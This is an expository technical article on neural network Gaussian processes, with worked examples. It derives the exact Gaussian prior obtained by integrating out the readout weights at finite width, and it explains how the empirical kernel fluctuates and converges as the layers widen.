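# Gaussian process priors of wide neural networks and the kernel left by integrating out the readout weights

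## Random networks, kernels and Gaussian processes

A neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) is the probability distribution over functions that a neural network with random weights approaches as its hidden layers grow wide. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start at random values before training. Each random draw of the weights gives a different function, even before the network has seen any data. The distribution of this random function is hard to write down for a network of modest size, but for a very wide network the outputs at any chosen inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. A function of two inputs, called the kernel, completely determines that Gaussian distribution.

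This matters to theorists of deep learning, who want to know the state from which training starts. It also matters to Bayesian statisticians, who put probabilities on a network's weights and want to know what they have thereby assumed about the function. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) mention both motives in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, and argue that the Bayesian approach makes little sense without an understanding of the prior assumptions.

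### A network with one hidden layer

One hidden layer is enough to see the effect. The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

h_i(x) = Σ_j V_ij x_j, for i = 1, …, N

f(x) = Σ_i w_i φ(h_i(x))

A hidden layer of width N has N units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the input, its pre-activation h_i(x), using the input weights V_ij. A fixed nonlinearity φ then turns the pre-activation into the unit's activation. Common choices are tanh and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without φ, the network would be a linear function of x. The readout weights w_i combine the activations into the output f(x).

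The features of x are the activations of the last hidden layer, which here is the only one. For P inputs x_1, …, x_P, they form a P × N matrix Φ with one row per input and one column per unit. The vector of P outputs is **f** = Φw. Practical networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each pre-activation and to the output. The formulas below omit biases, because an independent Gaussian output bias of variance σ_b² only adds σ_b² to every covariance.

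Terminology and notation vary between papers. Matthews and colleagues call h_i(x) the activation and φ(h_i(x)) the activity, while Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, call them the pre-activation and post-activation. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, use g_w for the constant written σ_w² below.

### Why the readout variance carries a factor 1/N

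Random initialisation means drawing every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The input weights V_ij have variance σ_v²/d and the readout weights w_i have variance σ_w²/N, where σ_v² and σ_w² stay constant as the network grows.

To see where the 1/N comes from, let the readout weights have some variance s² and look at the output for one input x. It is a sum of N terms w_i φ(h_i(x)). Each term has mean zero, because w_i has mean zero and is independent of the features. Each has variance s² E[φ(h(x))²], the same for every unit, since all units follow the same distribution (which is why the subscript can go). The terms are also uncorrelated, because E[w_i w_j] = 0 for two different units. Variances of uncorrelated terms add, so

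Var f(x) = N s² E[φ(h(x))²].

With s² fixed, the variance grows in proportion to N. For example, if s = 1 and the units are ReLUs whose pre-activations have variance 1, then E[φ²] = 1/2, and the output has a standard deviation of about 7 with 100 units and about 71 with 10,000. Setting s² = σ_w²/N cancels this growth and gives Var f(x) = σ_w² E[φ(h(x))²] at every width. Among powers of N, only 1/N keeps the variance finite and nonzero as N grows, since a power that shrinks faster would push the output to zero.

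In his lecture slides *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, Radford Neal (2012) plots sample functions from networks with 1 and 100 hidden units. The readout weights have a standard deviation of 4 in the first network and 4/√100 = 0.4 in the second, and both plots use the same vertical axis. The readout weights control how far the function ranges up and down, and, at least with many units, the input weights control how wiggly it is.

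Under this scaling, each readout weight shrinks like 1/√N, and each hidden unit contributes on average 1/N of the output's variance. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes hidden units in the limit as "individually of no importance".

The input weights are scaled the same way, with d in place of N, so h_i(x) has variance σ_v²|x|²/d. It is exactly Gaussian at any width, because the x_j are fixed numbers and a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian. The output f(x) is generally not Gaussian at finite width, because it multiplies random readout weights by random features. For example, a network with a single ReLU unit outputs exactly zero with probability 1/2, while a Gaussian variable with positive variance is exactly zero with probability 0.

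### Covariance matrices and the multivariate Gaussian

A variance describes the output at one input. A function has many inputs, and one also needs to know how the outputs at different inputs vary together. For variables with mean zero the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) is E[f(x) f(x′)], and the same addition as before gives

E[f(x) f(x′)] = σ_w² E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))].

For P inputs these numbers form a P × P covariance matrix K, with the variances on the diagonal. The vector **f** is multivariate Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K if its probability density is

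p(**f**) = |2πK|^(−1/2) exp(−½ **f**ᵀ K⁻¹ **f**),

where |·| is the determinant. Murray and Onken (2020) stress in their course notes that the mean and the covariances define a Gaussian distribution completely. This is a special property. In general two distributions can agree in every covariance and still differ, for instance in how often they produce extreme values. The covariance formula above contains no N at all, so a network with one hidden unit and a network with a million have the same K. What changes with width is the shape of the distribution around that K.

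This subject relies mainly on two facts about Gaussian variables. Weighted sums of jointly Gaussian variables are jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, which is false for random variables in general. The second fact matters for a network with two outputs that share one set of features but have separate readout weights. These outputs are uncorrelated at any width, but at finite width they still depend on each other, because a draw of large features tends to make both large. Lee and colleagues point out that in the infinite-width limit the outputs are jointly Gaussian, so they become independent even though they use the same features.

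### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the outputs at inputs x and x′. For any list of inputs, the matrix of kernel values must be positive semi-definite, which means that no weighted sum of the outputs has negative variance.

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook, define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. Here the variables are the values f(x), one for each possible input x. It helps to picture a function as an infinitely long vector indexed by x, as in the Cambridge course notes *Gaussian Processes*. A mean function and a kernel specify the process, and for the networks here the mean is zero.

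A random function from the process can be plotted without handling the infinite vector. One picks P inputs, computes their P × P covariance matrix from the kernel, draws one Gaussian vector with that covariance and plots its entries. Adding another input leaves the distribution at the earlier ones unchanged. Matthews and colleagues use this consistency and a theorem of Kolmogorov to conclude that a single distribution over functions agrees with the Gaussian distribution at every finite list of inputs.

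Rasmussen and Williams take the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−½|x − x′|²), as their running example. Under this kernel, outputs have correlation 0.995 at inputs 0.1 apart and about 0.01 at inputs 3 apart. Functions drawn from the Gaussian process are therefore smooth and vary over distances of roughly 1.

Neal's 2012 slides derive a kernel of the same form from random features, using a limit similar to that of a wide network. The features are sin(ωx) and cos(ωx) for a single input x, with each frequency ω drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance ρ². Because sin a sin b + cos a cos b = cos(a − b), each sine-cosine pair contributes cos(ω(x − x′)) to the covariance. As the number of frequencies grows, the average of these contributions tends to the fixed kernel exp(−ρ²(x − x′)²/2).

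A neural network's kernel depends on its nonlinearity φ. Neal's 2022 talk describes two cases. If φ is smooth, the correlation between outputs at nearby inputs falls below 1 in proportion to the squared distance between the inputs, and the functions are smooth. If φ is a step function, the correlation falls in proportion to the distance itself, and the functions are jagged, like a Brownian motion path.

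### Priors over weights and priors over functions

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that expresses what one assumes before seeing data. The posterior is that distribution conditioned on the data, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the data. For example, suppose the outputs f(x) and f(x′) each have prior mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. After an exact observation f(x) = 2, f(x′) has mean 1.8 and variance 0.19.

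A prior over neural networks is most naturally a prior over their weights, and the usual choice is the Gaussian distribution used for random initialisation. Each setting of the weights computes one function, so a prior over weights induces a prior over functions, in which the probability of a set of functions is the total probability of the weight settings that compute a function in the set. Many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves f unchanged. This is part of why a weight prior is hard to judge by inspection. Neal (1994) wrote that it "lacks any direct meaning", since what matters is the prior over functions that it implies.

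Williams showed in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996) that a network's Bayesian predictions depend only on its prior over functions. The prediction at a new input is an average over the posterior of the weights, but it can be rewritten so that the weight prior enters only through the joint prior of the function values at the training inputs and the new input. Two networks with the same prior over functions therefore make the same Bayesian predictions, however different their weights. If that prior is a Gaussian process, matrix algebra replaces the average over weights.

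The Gaussian process limit holds only if the constants σ_v² and σ_w² stay fixed. Williams explains why it fails if the readout variance is also drawn at random and integrated out, as Bayesians often do with unknown quantities. All readout weights then share one random scale, so the contributions of the hidden units are no longer independent and the central limit theorem does not apply. The prior is still a Gaussian process for each value of the variance, but overall it is a mixture of these processes.

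### From Neal's question to deep networks

Neal was a doctoral student at the University of Toronto when he asked what prior over functions a weight prior implies. The usual advice then was to keep networks small so that they would not fit the noise in the training data. Neal thought this made little sense for a Bayesian, since real relationships are rarely a sum of a few tanh functions, so he let the number of hidden units, N, go to infinity. The output is a sum of N independent terms with the same distribution and finite variance, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows. The multivariate form of the theorem shows that the outputs at any finite list of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which makes the limit a Gaussian process. His 1994 report also covers priors with much heavier tails. If the readout weights follow a Cauchy distribution whose width shrinks like 1/N,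 the network has a different limit, in which individual hidden units still have a visible effect.

Williams called Neal's result an existence proof because it gave no formula for the kernel. He supplied formulas for two nonlinearities, a sigmoid (the error function) and a Gaussian bump, and remarked that it may, paradoxically, be easier to compute with infinite networks than with finite ones. He also compared finite sigmoid networks with one input to the matching Gaussian process. The networks generally needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well, though in some draws ten were enough.

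Extending the correspondence to deep networks took another two decades, although Lee and colleagues credit Neal with suggesting that it might be possible. In 2009 Cho and Saul composed kernels layer by layer to imitate deep networks, and according to Matthews and colleagues they reached the correct recursion by an incorrect argument. Hazan and Jaakkola built kernels for networks with two hidden layers in 2015. Two papers at the same 2018 conference treated networks of any fixed depth. Lee and colleagues, who introduced the name NNGP, took the layer widths to infinity one after another, so that each layer receives input that is already exactly Gaussian. Matthews and colleagues let all the widths grow together. This is closer to how people build networks, but convergence is much harder to prove.

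### The argument in two steps

Neal applied the central limit theorem to the whole sum at once. This works for any readout distribution with finite variance, but it doesn't show what happens at finite width. When the readout weights are Gaussian, one can treat their randomness separately from that of the hidden weights, as Helias and colleagues do.

First hold the input weights fixed. The features are then fixed numbers and **f** = Φw is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so integrating out the readout weights leaves an exactly Gaussian **f**, at any width, with covariance K̂ = (σ_w²/N)ΦΦᵀ. This empirical kernel changes from one draw of the input weights to the next, which makes the full prior a mixture of Gaussians:

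p(**f**) = ∫ N(**f**; 0, K̂) p(K̂) dK̂,

where N(**f**; 0, K̂) stands for the Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance K̂.

Each entry of K̂ is σ_w² times an average over N independent hidden units, so as N grows with the P inputs fixed, it converges to its expected value K(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))]. Because K̂ no longer varies in this limit, the mixture becomes a single Gaussian with covariance K.

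## Integrating out the readout weights at a fixed width

Integrating out the readout weights means averaging over all networks that have the same hidden weights, and so the same features, but different readout weights. One can compute this average exactly at any width N.

### The covariance and the Gaussian integral

Write φ_i(x) for the activation of unit i at input x, so that f(x) = Σ_i w_i φ_i(x). For two inputs,

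E[f(x) f(x′) | Φ] = Σ_i Σ_k φ_i(x) φ_k(x′) E[w_i w_k],

where "| Φ" means that the features stay fixed. E[w_i w_k] equals σ_w²/N if i = k and zero otherwise, so the double sum collapses to

K̂(x, x′) = (σ_w²/N) Σ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′).

For P inputs, this is the empirical kernel K̂ = (σ_w²/N)ΦΦᵀ. It replaces the expectation over features in the whole network's covariance formula with a sum over this particular network's N units.

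The Gaussian shape follows from the rule about weighted sums of Gaussian variables, but doing the integral also covers cases where K̂ has no inverse and the Gaussian density formula breaks down. We use the characteristic function, E[exp(j **t**ᵀ**f**)], where **t** is any list of P numbers and j is the imaginary unit (i already numbers the hidden units). This function always exists and uniquely determines the distribution.

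Since **f** = Φw, the exponent **t**ᵀ**f** equals Σ_i u_i w_i with u = Φᵀ**t**. The weights are independent, so the expectation splits into a product of N one-dimensional integrals. With s² = σ_w²/N, each of them is

∫ (2πs²)^(−1/2) exp(−w²/(2s²) + j u_i w) dw.

Completing the square turns the exponent into −(w − j s² u_i)²/(2s²) − s² u_i²/2. The first part integrates to 1, which leaves exp(−s² u_i²/2). Multiplying the N factors gives

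E[exp(j **t**ᵀ**f**) | Φ] = exp(−(σ_w²/2N) Σ_i u_i²) = exp(−½ **t**ᵀK̂**t**),

and this is the characteristic function of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K̂. Lee and colleagues, who use the same step in an appendix, call the correspondence "exact even for finite width".

Helias and colleagues point out that individual hidden units can no longer be distinguished in this expression, because only a sum over all units remains. If R is any N × N rotation matrix, the features ΦR give the same K̂ as Φ, because RRᵀ is the identity. Networks whose features differ by a rotation therefore have the same distribution of outputs, even if no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other.

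### In what sense the variance depends on data

The variance of the output at x is σ_w²/N times the squared length of the feature vector of x. An input that activates many units strongly therefore has a more variable output than one that leaves most of them near zero. The variance depends on the inputs but not on the labels.

*A theory of data variability in Neural Network Bayesian inference* (Lindner, Dahmen and colleagues, 2023) uses a classification task in which each input is a list of pixels with values +1 or −1, and a parameter p sets how strongly the two classes differ. At p = 1 all members of a class are identical, and the matrix of input overlaps has clean blocks, one for each class. At p = 0.5 the pixels carry no information about the class and the blocks disappear. In the paper's infinitely wide network, the output kernel depends only on the architecture and these overlaps. The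 kernel can therefore reflect the classes if the inputs do, but reassigning the labels at random would not change it.

The same holds for K̂ at finite width, except that it also depends on the draw of the hidden weights. The labels matter only when we condition on them, which makes some settings of the hidden weights more probable than others.

### Two inputs and three hidden units

Take σ_w² = 1 and N = 3, and suppose that the hidden weights give input x₁ the features (2, 0, 1) and input x₂ the features (1, 1, 0). Then

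f(x₁) = 2w₁ + w₃ and f(x₂) = w₁ + w₂,

where each weight has variance 1/3. The inner products of the feature vectors are 5, 2 and 2, so K̂ has variances 5/3 and 2/3 on its diagonal and the covariance 2/3 off it. The correlation is 2/√10, or about 0.63. All of it comes from the first unit, the only one that responds to both inputs.

With an output bias of variance σ_b², the covariance matrix becomes K̂ + σ_b²**11**ᵀ, where **11**ᵀ is the P × P matrix of ones. With σ_b² = 1/3, the variances in the example rise to 2 and 1, the covariance to 1 and the correlation to about 0.71. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) treats the bias as one more readout weight by appending the constant σ_b to the scaled features σ_w φ_i(x)/√N. Biases in the hidden layers add no extra term because they only change the features.

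### The rank of the empirical kernel

Let a_i be the column of Φ that lists the activations of unit i at all P inputs. Then K̂ = (σ_w²/N) Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ. Each of the N terms has rank at most one, so K̂ has rank at most N (or N + 1 with an output bias), however many inputs there are. A lemma in Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, shows that when N ≥ P, K̂ is positive definite, and so invertible, if and only if Φ has rank P, that is, if no input's features are a weighted sum of the other inputs' features.

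If a third input in the example has features (3, 1, 1), the sum of the first two lists, then f(x₃) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) for every choice of readout weights. The 3 × 3 matrix K̂ has rank 2, and any two outputs determine the third. With four inputs and three units, some linear relation of this kind must hold whatever the features are. One set of simulations in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden layers of 200 units. At 1,000 inputs, such a network has an empirical kernel with at least 800 zero eigenvalues.

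Given its features, a finite network is a Gaussian process that Pleiss and Cunningham, in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, call degenerate because its covariance function corresponds to a finite basis. They use a pseudoinverse of K̂ where the inverse doesn't exist. The squared exponential kernel, by contrast, gives an invertible covariance matrix for any number of distinct inputs.

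### Bayesian linear regression on fixed features

With the features fixed, the network is a linear model whose unknowns are the N readout weights, and the Gaussian distribution of these weights is the prior. If each observed label is y = f(x) + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise of variance κ, the model is Bayesian linear regression with φ_1(x), …, φ_N(x) in place of the raw inputs.

One can solve this regression in two ways. The first works with the weights. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of w by the likelihood of the labels, and the most probable w minimises

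|**y** − Φw|²/(2κ) + N|w|²/(2σ_w²),

which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, known as ridge regression. The solution is ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ**y** with λ = Nκ/σ_w², and because the posterior of w is Gaussian, ŵ is also its mean. The second way never mentions the weights. It treats the outputs as Gaussian with covariance K̂ and predicts

f̂(x) = **k̂**(x)ᵀ(K̂ + κI)⁻¹**y**,

where **k̂**(x) lists the values of K̂ between x and the training inputs. The two predictions agree because of the matrix identity (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

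The two routes agree in the three-unit example. Suppose κ = 1/3 and the label at x₁ is 1. The second route predicts the covariance 2/3 divided by 5/3 + 1/3 at x₂, which is 1/3. The first route has λ = 1, so ŵ = (2, 0, 1)/(5 + 1), and its inner product with the features (1, 1, 0) of x₂ is also 1/3.

The first route inverts an N × N matrix and the second a P × P matrix, so which one takes less computation depends on N and P. Adding κ to the diagonal also removes the rank problem, because K̂ + κI is invertible even when K̂ is not.

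The Bayesian last layer method applies the same algebra to a trained network, freezing its features and putting a Gaussian distribution on the readout weights alone. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026), the matrix ΦΦᵀ of last-layer features gives the method's predictive uncertainty. This kernel has the same formula as the one derived above, but its features come from training, so it depends on the labels. It also leaves out any uncertainty about the earlier layers.

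### Several outputs share one kernel

A network often has more than one output, for example one for each class in a classification task. With D outputs, the readout weights form an N × D matrix with one column per output. The columns are independent, so given the features the outputs are independent too, and each has the same covariance K̂:

E[f_a(x) f_b(x′) | Φ] = K̂(x, x′) if a = b, and 0 otherwise.

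By the law of large numbers, the average of f_a(x) f_a(x′) over the D outputs of a single network tends to K̂(x, x′) as D grows with the hidden layers unchanged. One could therefore estimate K̂ from the outputs alone.

Each hidden unit in a deep network is in effect one more output of the layer beneath it, because its pre-activation is a sum of that layer's activations with Gaussian weights. Baglioni and colleagues write the pre-activations of one unit at the P inputs as a Gaussian vector whose covariance is the empirical kernel of the previous layer, with the vectors of different units independent given that layer. The prior is therefore a chain. The inputs fix the covariance of the first layer's pre-activations, the first layer's activations give a random kernel, that kernel fixes the distribution of the next one, and the last kernel is K̂.

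### Averaging over the hidden weights

The full prior over outputs averages over the hidden weights as well. Since they affect the distribution of **f** only through K̂, the result is the mixture of Gaussians

p(**f**) = E_K̂[N(**f**; 0, K̂)].

To sample from it, one draws the hidden weights, computes K̂ and then draws a Gaussian vector with covariance K̂.

To see how the mixture departs from a Gaussian, suppose the hidden weights in the example had only two equally likely values, the one used above and another that gives x₁ the features (0, 1, 1) and x₂ the features (1, 0, 0). Under the second value the variances are 2/3 and 1/3, and the covariance is zero. The mixture has variances 7/6 and 1/2 and covariance 1/3, the averages of the two cases. Its density at the origin is 0.266, compared with 0.232 for a Gaussian with the same covariance. The mixture has more probability than the Gaussian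 both near zero and far from it.

When P is larger than N, the Gaussian inside the average has no density, because for each draw the outputs lie in a subspace of at most N dimensions. The formula still holds if N(**f**; 0, K̂) is read as a probability distribution and not as a density. The characteristic function, E[exp(−½ **t**ᵀK̂**t**)], avoids the issue, and Baglioni and colleagues start their analysis from it. The average itself may still have a density. For example, with a single linear hidden unit and two inputs that are not multiples of each other, the pair of outputs lies on a line through the origin for each draw of the input weights, but the line changes from draw to draw, and together the lines fill the plane.

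In ReLU networks, however, all the units can be off at once. With one hidden layer and no biases, this happens at a given nonzero input with probability 2^(−N), and the output is then exactly zero. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes the distribution of a deep ReLU network's output vector as a scale mixture of normal distributions, in which only the overall size of the covariance is random. The exact prior also has an atom at the zero vector, which the paper's analysis omits.

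Averaging over K̂ also makes the outputs of a finite network depend on each other. The joint distribution of D outputs is the average of a product, E_K̂[Π_a N(**f**_a; 0, K̂)], which differs from the product of the averages. For example, with a single ReLU unit, two outputs are both zero at a given input with probability 1/2, whereas independent outputs would both be zero with probability 1/4.

### Linear networks, where the mixture has a closed form

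For most nonlinearities nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of K̂. Networks without a nonlinearity are an exception. With one hidden layer, ΦΦᵀ is then a sum of N outer products of independent Gaussian vectors, and the distribution of such a sum has a name, the Wishart distribution. Baglioni and colleagues use one property of it in particular: for any fixed **t**, the ratio **t**ᵀK̂**t** / **t**ᵀK**t** is distributed as

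q = (z₁² + … + z_N²)/N,

where the z_i are independent standard Gaussians and K is the mean of K̂. The distribution of q does not depend on **t**. The characteristic function needs K̂ only in the combination **t**ᵀK̂**t**, so one can replace the random matrix by qK and write

p(**f**) = E_q[N(**f**; 0, qK)].

A random P × P matrix has become one random number with mean 1 and variance 2/N.

This holds even though K̂ is not a multiple of K in any particular network, because we can also integrate in the other order. If we fix the readout weights and average over the input weights, the outputs are again Gaussian, since they are linear in the input weights too. Their covariance is now K multiplied by |w|²/σ_w², and this factor has the same distribution as q. The same prior is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with random covariance matrix K̂ if we integrate out the readout weights first, and with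 a random multiple of K as covariance if we integrate out the input weights first.

*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) extends the reduction to deep linear networks with D outputs, replacing q with one D × D Wishart matrix for each hidden layer. For nonlinear networks, Baglioni and colleagues approximate the kernel's fluctuations as Wishart.

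### What the exact step requires

The derivation treated the features as constants, so all of its conditions concern the readout weights. The hidden-layer weights could be uniform, heavy-tailed, correlated with each other or not random at all, and φ could be any function.

The first is that the weights are Gaussian. If the weights in the three-unit example were instead +1/√3 or −1/√3 with equal probability, their variance would still be 1/3 and K̂ would be the same, but f(x₁) = 2w₁ + w₃ could take only four values, ±1.73 and ±0.58. With such weights, the distribution of f(x₁) becomes Gaussian only in the limit of many units, by Neal's central limit argument.

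Equal variances and independence between the readout weights are less important. If the weights are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the outputs have covariance ΦΣΦᵀ and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Apollonio and colleagues relax the assumption further because the weights of trained networks show dependencies and heavy tails. In their prior, each hidden unit has its own random variance, shared by all the weights leaving that unit. The usual prior is the special case in which this variance is always 1/N. Given the features and the variances, the outputs are still Gaussian, so the prior is still a mixture of Gaussians. But with suitable random variances, it remains a mixture even when the network is infinitely wide.

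Replacing E[w_i w_k | Φ] with δ_ik σ_w²/N also assumes that the readout weights are independent of the features. Training breaks this independence by adjusting the readout to the features, so the result applies to the prior and not to a trained network.

In some architectures, the readout weights depend on the features from the start. Consider a network with one positive number x as input, ReLU units, and readout weights equal to the input weights, so that f(x) = Σ_i V_i φ(V_i x). A unit with positive V_i contributes V_i²x, and a unit with negative V_i contributes nothing. The output is therefore never negative, whereas a Gaussian with mean zero is negative half the time. Once the features are fixed, the output is no longer random, because each active unit's feature determines its readout weight.

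*Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders* (2019) contains a larger example. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and in this one the output is (1/m)Wφ(Wᵀx), with m hidden units and the same random matrix W on both sides. The expected squared distance between output and input is

(σ²/2 − 1)²|x|² + (2d + 3)σ⁴|x|²/(4m),

where σ² is the variance of the weights. As m grows, the output tends to (σ²/2)x, a fixed multiple of the input. At σ² = 2 the untrained network already copies its input almost perfectly: for an input of length 1 with 10 coordinates and 1,000 hidden units, the expected squared error is 0.023. With two independent matrices and the same factor 1/m, the output would have mean zero and shrink towards zero.

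Language models often share weights in a similar way. Their input embedding matrix holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and their readout matrix turns the last hidden features into one score per token. Weight tying makes the readout matrix the transpose of the embedding matrix. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, BERT and Gemma among the models that do this. Qwen3 models tie the two matrices up to 4 billion parameters and keep them separate from 8 billion upwards. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 also keep them separate at larger sizes. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes tying as still standard in many small and medium-sized models, such as SmolLM2. Models tie the matrices mainly to save parameters. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, the two matrices account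 for over 73 percent of the total.

Tying the readout weights to the embeddings breaks the exact step only for the scores of tokens that occur in the P texts. The features of a text depend only on the embedding vectors of the tokens in it. If the vectors of different tokens are independent, then the vector of a token that occurs in none of the P texts is independent of the features, and the token's score is still exactly Gaussian given them.

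The readout weights can still be integrated out when the network reuses its other weights. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every position of a sequence. Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, explains that this breaks the layer-by-layer argument, because conditioning on the earlier pre-activations changes the distribution of a matrix that the network will use again. But his recurrent network has a separate readout vector, and his general theorem requires that each readout vector appear nowhere else in the program. If the network processes two sentences of seven and nine words and gives one output after each word, it produces 16 outputs. Given the hidden states, these are jointly Gaussian at any width, and their 16 × 16 covariance matrix is K̂ with the hidden states as features.

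## Why the kernel becomes deterministic in a wide layer

In a network with one hidden layer, the randomness of the empirical kernel K̂ averages out as the layer widens, and the mixture of Gaussians approaches a single Gaussian.

### An average over independent units

Fix P inputs and look at one hidden unit. Its pre-activations at these inputs form a Gaussian vector, in which the entries for x and x′ have covariance σ_v² xᵀx′/d. No two units share an input weight, so the vectors of different units are independent and follow the same distribution. Each entry K̂(x, x′) is therefore an ordinary average of N independent terms σ_w² φ(h_i(x)) φ(h_i(x′)), and the law of large numbers takes it to the expected value of a single term,

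K(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))].

This requires E[φ(h(x))²] to be finite at every input, which also makes the expected products finite. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026), in *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, point out that the common nonlinearities satisfy this condition: tanh and the sigmoid are bounded, and ReLU grows only linearly. A nonlinearity has to grow about as fast as φ(z) = exp(z²) to violate it, and even that function does so only if the pre-activations have variance 1/4 or more.

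The matrix K̂ has P(P + 1)/2 distinct entries, and this number stays fixed as N grows, so all the entries converge together. But when P is larger than N, K̂ has zero eigenvalues that K usually lacks, even if every entry is close to its limit.

The outputs also converge in distribution to a Gaussian with covariance K. Their characteristic function at finite width is E[exp(−½ **t**ᵀK̂**t**)], where the average is over the hidden weights. The exponential always lies between 0 and 1, so rare draws with a huge K̂ cannot distort the average, which tends to exp(−½ **t**ᵀK**t**). This limit is the characteristic function of the Gaussian, and convergence of characteristic functions implies convergence of the distributions.

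### The central limit theorem on the output sum

To follow Neal's and Williams's central limit argument in detail, take any list **t** of P numbers and write the weighted sum of outputs as

**t**ᵀ**f** = Σ_i w_i u_i, with u_i = Σ_μ t_μ φ(h_i(x_μ)).

The N terms are independent, each with mean zero and variance **t**ᵀK**t**/N, so the characteristic function of one term is 1 − **t**ᵀK**t**/(2N) plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/N. Multiplying N such factors gives exp(−½ **t**ᵀK**t**) in the limit. This holds for every **t**, so the joint distribution of the P outputs converges to a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K.

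The argument uses only the mean and variance of w_i, so the readout weights need not be Gaussian. Williams assumed bounded hidden units, which makes every moment finite. The theorem of Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves requires only independent weights with mean zero and finite variance, and a finite E[φ²], so it covers ReLU.

Helias and colleagues set an exercise in which the readout weights are drawn uniformly between −g/√N and g/√N. Each weight has a fourth cumulant (the part of its fourth moment that a Gaussian of equal variance would not have) of −2g⁴/(15N²). The sum of N such terms is of order 1/N and vanishes in the limit. But each weight has variance g²/(3N), so a network with Gaussian weights of variance g²/N has a limiting kernel three times as large. The kernels would match if the interval were √3 times as wide.

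The classical central limit theorem requires independent hidden units, but the argument that integrates out Gaussian readout weights only requires K̂ to converge to a fixed matrix. This is useful in deep networks, where the units of the second hidden layer depend on each other through the first layer's random kernel.

### How much the kernel fluctuates

The variance of an average of N independent terms is the variance of one term divided by N. Take ReLU units and a single input whose pre-activation h has variance s². ReLU removes the negative half of a symmetric distribution, so the moments of φ(h) are half those of h:

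E[φ²] = s²/2 and E[φ⁴] = 3s⁴/2.

The variance of φ² is therefore 3s⁴/2 − s⁴/4 = 5s⁴/4. Dividing by the squared mean, s⁴/4, and by N gives

Var K̂(x, x) / K(x, x)² = 5/N.

The relative standard deviation of K̂ is √(5/N), which does not depend on the weight variances or the length of the input. It is 10 percent at N = 500 and about 3 percent at N = 5,000. The typical size of the output is proportional to the square root of K̂, so it varies by about half as much, or 5 percent at N = 500.

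The relative variance of 5/N has two sources. The spread in the active units' pre-activations contributes 4/N, twice the 2/N of a linear network, because only N/2 units are active on average. The number of active units also varies from draw to draw, which contributes the other 1/N.

The constant depends on the nonlinearity. If φ(h) is the sign of h, then φ² is always 1 and K̂(x, x) equals K(x, x) at every width. The relative variance is large when units rarely respond. If a unit outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the relative variance is (1/p − 1)/N, so with p = 0.01 and 500 units the relative standard deviation is 44 percent. Williams's Gaussian bump units behave much like this when their centres are scattered over a region far larger than one bump. He expected such networks to need more hidden units for the same accuracy.

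Kernel entries for two different inputs also fluctuate. If x and x′ are orthogonal, their pre-activations are independent. For ReLU units and inputs of equal length, φφ′ then has mean s²/(2π) and its square has mean s⁴/4, so the entry's relative variance is (π² − 1)/N, or about 8.9/N. In absolute terms, this entry fluctuates less than the diagonal ones. With tanh units, the limiting covariance between orthogonal inputs is zero, but a finite network gives them a random correlation of order 1/√N.

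### The probability of an atypical kernel

By the central limit theorem, K̂ itself is approximately Gaussian close to K, with a variance proportional to 1/N. This approximation is poor for kernels far from K, and large deviation theory, the part of probability theory that deals with rare events, replaces it there. For large N and a fixed number of inputs,

p(K̂) ≈ exp(−Nγ(K̂)),

where γ is called the rate function. Helias and colleagues obtain it from the distribution of a single unit. If **φ** lists the activations of one unit at the P inputs, then

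γ(C) = sup_k { tr(kC) − ln E[exp(σ_w² **φ**ᵀk**φ**)] },

where the supremum is over symmetric P × P matrices k. The width N appears nowhere in γ. It enters only as the factor in front.

γ(C) is the exponential decay rate, per hidden unit, of the kernel's probability density at C. It is zero at C = K and positive everywhere else, so any particular departure from K becomes exponentially improbable as the layer widens, and doubling the width squares the exponential factor.

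Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, work out an explicit case, a linear layer with one input. With r = K̂/K,

γ = ½(r − ln r − 1).

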